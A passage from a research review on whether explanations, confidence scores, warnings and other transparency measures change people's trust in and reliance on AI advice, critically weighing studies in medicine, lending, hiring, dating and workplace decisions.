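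*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covered research up to May 2025 and included 45 studies, each with at least 30 decision-makers. Their findings on explanations were even more mixed.

| Outcome | Studies | Explanations raised it | No effect | Explanations lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and similar attitudes | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
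| Performance with AI | 13 | 5 | 6 | 2 |

Counts like these give a small study as much weight as a large one. They also leave out an important moderator, whether the AI is right. In two of the three studies where trust fell, it fell when explanations accompanied incorrect advice, as it should. But in three studies, explanations harmed performance more when the AI was wrong, because they led clinicians to accept its mistakes.

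Expertise has a more consistent relationship with trust. Four of the five studies that compared the attitudes of more and less expert clinicians found that the more expert ones trusted AI less or thought it less helpful. However, researchers can only measure expertise, not assign it to participants, and each team defined it differently.

There is much less evidence on whether expertise changes the effect of an explanation. In one study that Jackson and colleagues cite, experts rated the quality of explanations lower than nonexperts did. In another, explanations helped experts but not nonexperts when the AI was unsure. General knowledge of AI may matter less than Rehman's survey suggests, since one study found that educational interventions did not change clinicians' trust.

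Experts may also have better ways to check a model than reading its explanation. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), 42 of 46 participants said they could not trust a model without explainability. If a model contradicted their diagnosis, 16 residents and 10 senior radiologists said they would study its explanation. Many of the senior radiologists, unlike the residents, said they would also ask colleagues or consult the literature. These are stated intentions, and people under time pressure may check less than they expect.

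Clinicians at the same level can also respond differently. In Nicolson and colleagues' experiment on estimating the age of a pregnancy, clinicians who found the explanations helpful gave more high and more low confidence ratings after seeing them, while the others mostly chose the middle of the scale. The first group may have used the explanations to separate good estimates from bad ones. However, the researchers could only ask clinicians whether they found the explanations helpful, not assign them to do so, so the two groups might have differed anyway.

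Interviews suggest that clinicians want experience with an AI system as well as explanations of its output. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, clinicians wanted to know why the system flagged a patient as high risk, but they also expected to compare its predictions with their own judgment for some time before trusting it. Clinicians in the study by Darla and colleagues described a similar attitude as "trust, but verify".

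*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies and found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence. Relevant explanations, confidence scores and feedback on performance seemed to help. But three of the 11 reported over-reliance or similar biases, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

### People who enjoy thinking hard

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, found that people with a high *need for cognition*, the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking, caught fewer of a model's mistakes when it reported low confidence. Such people might be expected to examine explanations closely and catch more.

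A reanalysis covered two experiments in which 242 people assessed loan or job applications with AI advice. Some participants saw how much each feature of the application had counted toward the advice, while others saw a more general account of the model, such as a rule. The feature explanations reduced copying of the model's wrong answers from about 28% to 11% among people with low need for cognition, but raised it from 17% to about 24% among people with high need for cognition.

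This result is fragile because it rests on 133 decisions divided among four groups, with *p* = .041. The percentages also differ greatly from those implied by the paper's regression, although the directions match. For the hiring task, the regression coefficients imply a fall from 81% to 62% in the first group and a rise from 67% to 80% in the second.

Cau and Spano randomly assigned the kind of explanation but only measured participants' need for cognition. They pooled the two experiments, so neither replicates the other. Their earlier analysis of the hiring experiment found that need for cognition did not reduce over-reliance. The comparison also had no group without explanations and was of reliance rather than trust, so it can't show whether need for cognition changes the link between transparency and trust.

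The model's stated confidence had a clearer effect. When the model was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that participants decided correctly, while feature explanations raised those odds by 46%. Applications on which the model was highly confident may also have been easier to judge, which would exaggerate the effect of confidence.

### Operators and end users

A loan officer who operates an AI system and an applicant whose loan depends on it may want different things from an explanation. *Trust Me, I'm Transparent* (Jantzen, Philipp and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 335 people, each in the role of either operator or end user. Participants read short scenarios about AI systems and rated higher-risk and lower-risk systems before and after seeing a structured description of the system.

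The description made the systems seem more competent in every condition, but trust rose only among operators. Their trust appeared to rise entirely because they saw the systems as more competent. Perhaps end users care more about how a system will treat them, which they may not learn from a description of how it works. Acceptance of the systems barely changed in either group.

Everyone saw the description, so some of the rise could come from answering the same questions twice, though that would not easily explain why only operators' trust rose. Jantzen and colleagues report that risk level also moderated the effects. They varied both role and risk within the scenarios, but the experiment still needs repeating with people who actually operate such systems and people affected by them.

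### When a system disappoints

People may want an explanation mainly when something surprises them. Penn State's *To explain or not?* describes an experiment in which 227 single people used a fictitious dating site. The site told them it normally generates five "Top Picks", then showed them two, five or ten.

People who received five matches trusted the system without needing an explanation. Those who received ten trusted it more after a simple explanation, while those who received only two needed a more detailed one. Because the researchers controlled the number of matches, participants' own attitudes did not determine who was disappointed. But each of the nine conditions had only about 25 people.

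An older experiment also found that explanations raised trust among disappointed people, but too much information could undo the gain. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) studied 103 learners on an online course who graded each other's essays. An algorithm then adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, lenient or inaccurate graders. Learners also graded their own essays, and were classed as disappointed if the grade they received was more than two points below their own. The table shows learners' average trust in the grading, on a scale from 0 to 6.

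| What learners saw | Disappointed | Not disappointed |
|---|---|---|
| Their grade | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Their grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| The same, plus the original grades from each peer | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Kizilcec randomly assigned how much information learners saw, but measured their disappointment rather than assigning it. The gap in trust between disappointed learners and the others changed significantly with the amount of information (*p* = .035), but Kizilcec didn't directly test the rise and fall in trust among disappointed learners. If about half the learners at each information level were disappointed, the *p*-value would be about .08 for the rise from 3.02 to 3.72 and about .03 for the fall to 2.77. One of the four trust questions was about how well learners understood the grading, so part of the fall may reflect confusion.

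Both experiments suggest that explanations matter little to people who got what they expected, so the later experiment partly replicates the earlier one. Their results seem to conflict on how much detail disappointed people need, but the experiments added different kinds of information. Kizilcec's learners saw the individual grades behind a result they already disliked, which may have drawn their attention back to it. Similarly, a rejected loan applicant might accept a description of the bank's procedure but become angry on seeing that one of three assessors had favored approval.

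### Longer explanations and explanations on request

More recent experiments have found benefits from longer explanations. In *Why should I trust you?*, Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 249 people to read either 55 or 120 words about why a website had recommended a health plan. The longer version raised perceived understanding by about 0.25 standard deviations and people's sense of assurance about the system by 0.28. The researchers had expected short explanations to work better for people who are not AI experts, because long ones might overload them.

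The researchers repeated the experiment with 235 people and car insurance recommendations, using explanations of 53 and 398 words. They also varied whether the explanation appeared automatically or only when people pressed a button. The table shows average perceived understanding on a five-point scale.

| How people got the explanation | Short version | Long version |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 3.62 | 3.88 |
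| By pressing a button | 3.64 | 3.59 |

The longer explanation again had a benefit when it appeared automatically, but not when people had to ask for it. Nizette and colleagues had predicted that giving people control would help them benefit from detail. One reason it did not may be that some people never pressed the button, so they saw the same page whichever version they had.

Feeling assured seems to have mattered more for people's trust than feeling they understood. The path coefficient from assurance to perceived competence was 0.61 in one experiment and 0.58 in the other, compared with 0.19 and 0.18 for understanding. The researchers measured assurance, understanding and perceived competence but did not vary them. Still, a long explanation may reassure people partly by looking thorough, which would fit the view that explanations persuade regardless of their accuracy.

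These results don't rule out Kizilcec's idea that trust rises with some information and falls with more, because each experiment compared only two lengths and finding a peak requires at least three. Length is also a crude measure, since a short explanation may be easier to check against the case than a long one.

### Telling users about a system's limits

Warning users, such as a bank's loan officers, that their software makes mistakes may not reduce their trust in it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested a similar warning with 418 people in the UK and found no fall in trust.

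Each participant judged an AI system's predictions for 15 photographs of skin lesions. They saw a melanoma score, a reliability score showing how familiar the model was with that kind of image, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. For each case, they rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy from 0 to 100. The 10% of participants who estimated accuracy best earned a bonus.

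The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five introductions. The fullest warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction for the same lesion. The averages below combine the ratings of trust and trustworthiness and come from the published coefficients.

| Introduction | Average trust, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Basic information without examples | 67 |
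| Two examples of confident predictions | 70 |
| Two examples of unconfident predictions | 71 |
| One example of each | 71 |
| One example of each, plus the warning | 73 |

The experiment gives no clear evidence that the warning itself changed trust in either direction. People who read the warning and saw two examples trusted the predictions about six points more than people who received only basic information. This difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for participants' knowledge, familiarity with similar systems and general willingness to trust AI. But the group with the warning trusted the predictions only about two points more than people who saw the same mix of examples without it, and chance could easily explain that difference (*p* = .42).

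On a 30-item trust questionnaire after the task, people who had read the warning also scored higher than those with basic information, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for the same characteristics.

Ventura and colleagues also asked whether the warning improved calibration. They compared participants' ratings with six benchmarks, such as how often the system was right on the cases each person saw. The warning group and the basic-information group differed significantly on three benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. The researchers had predicted that disclosing limits would give the best calibration, and they regard these results as partial support.

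The study concludes that the cases people saw mattered far more than the introduction. People saw one of five sets of cases, and the set accounted for about 31% of the variance in calibration, compared with 3% for the introduction. Part of the effect of the cases is arithmetic and would appear even if nobody noticed a difference between the sets. If everyone gave a rating of 70, their ratings would look perfectly calibrated on a set where the system is right 70% of the time and 20 points off on a set where it is right 90% of the time. The two factors accounted for similar shares of the variance in the trust ratings themselves, 6.4% for the cases and 5.4% for the introduction.

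Participants' calibration did not measurably improve as they saw more cases, which is unsurprising because they never learned which predictions were right. Without such feedback, participants in the experiment by Jones and colleagues didn't distinguish good assistants from bad ones either.

The three case-by-case ratings also correlated with one another at 0.87 to 0.93, so participants hardly distinguished trusting a prediction from thinking it accurate. The experiment used random assignment and a fairly large sample, but it needs repeating with feedback and with warnings about more than image quality. A warning about one specific weakness may even suggest that the developers are honest and have found the main problems.

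### Discomfort

Transparency can also increase trust in one way while reducing it in another. *Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making Transparency and Employees’ Trust* offers this as a partial explanation for the mixed results of earlier research. It proposes that when the 235 employees in its experiment were given an AI system's reasons, they saw the system as more effective but also felt uncomfortable. A system that explains its reasoning may seem more human and therefore more of a threat to their jobs, though the researchers did not measure how human it seemed.

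The published coefficients show how large each path was, in points on the seven-point trust scale.

| Path from disclosure to trust | Calculation | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived transparency alone | 0.544 × 0.203 | +0.110 |
| Perceived transparency, then effectiveness | 0.544 × 0.277 × 0.734 | +0.111 |
| Perceived transparency, then discomfort | 0.544 × 0.184 × −0.146 | −0.015 |
| Direct path | n/a | −0.119 |
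| Total, allowing for rounding | n/a | +0.086 |

The path through discomfort is statistically significant but cancels only about 7% of the gain from the two positive paths, so discomfort explains little of why trust barely rose. The estimated loss through the direct path is larger, but its 95% interval runs from −0.341 to 0.104, so it may be due to chance. The researchers randomly assigned disclosure but only measured the intermediate steps. This 2022 experiment is also the only one described in this section that tested discomfort.

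### A weaker sense of ownership

Detailed reasons may also make people feel that a decision is less their own. In *The Transparency Paradox* (Margondai, Willox and colleagues, 2026), 557 business students considered ten workplace decisions, such as whom to hire, with an AI recommendation for each. They were assigned at random to read either a brief statement or six to eight bullet points of reasons. They then rated statements such as "I would feel this decision is MY decision" from 1 to 5.

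Average perceived autonomy was 3.73 with detailed reasons and 3.84 with brief ones. The difference, about 0.19 standard deviations, is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The paper reports separate results for six of the ten decisions, and the difference was significant in only two of those six. Afterwards, the two groups reported similar confidence about working with AI.

Margondai and colleagues also argue that the effect depends on personality and sex. Detailed reasons lowered perceived autonomy by 0.14 points for men, which was statistically significant, and by 0.06 for women, which was not. They describe the men's loss as twice the women's. A significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other is not evidence that sex changes the effect. The test is whether the two losses differ from each other, and the published averages and standard deviations give a *p*-value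 of about .45 for that difference.

The result for openness to experience, a personality trait that includes intellectual curiosity, is somewhat stronger. With detailed reasons, autonomy fell by 0.16 points among students low in openness and rose by 0.06 among those high in it. The same calculation gives *p* ≈ .03, but the researchers tested about ten possible moderators, so one such result could easily arise by chance. The gain among open students is also too small to distinguish from zero, so the study doesn't establish that openness reverses the effect.

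The experiment did not measure trust. A loan officer who feels less ownership of a decision might trust the software as much as before but check its recommendation less carefully. Testing this would require an experiment that measures ownership, trust and checking, and includes some wrong recommendations.
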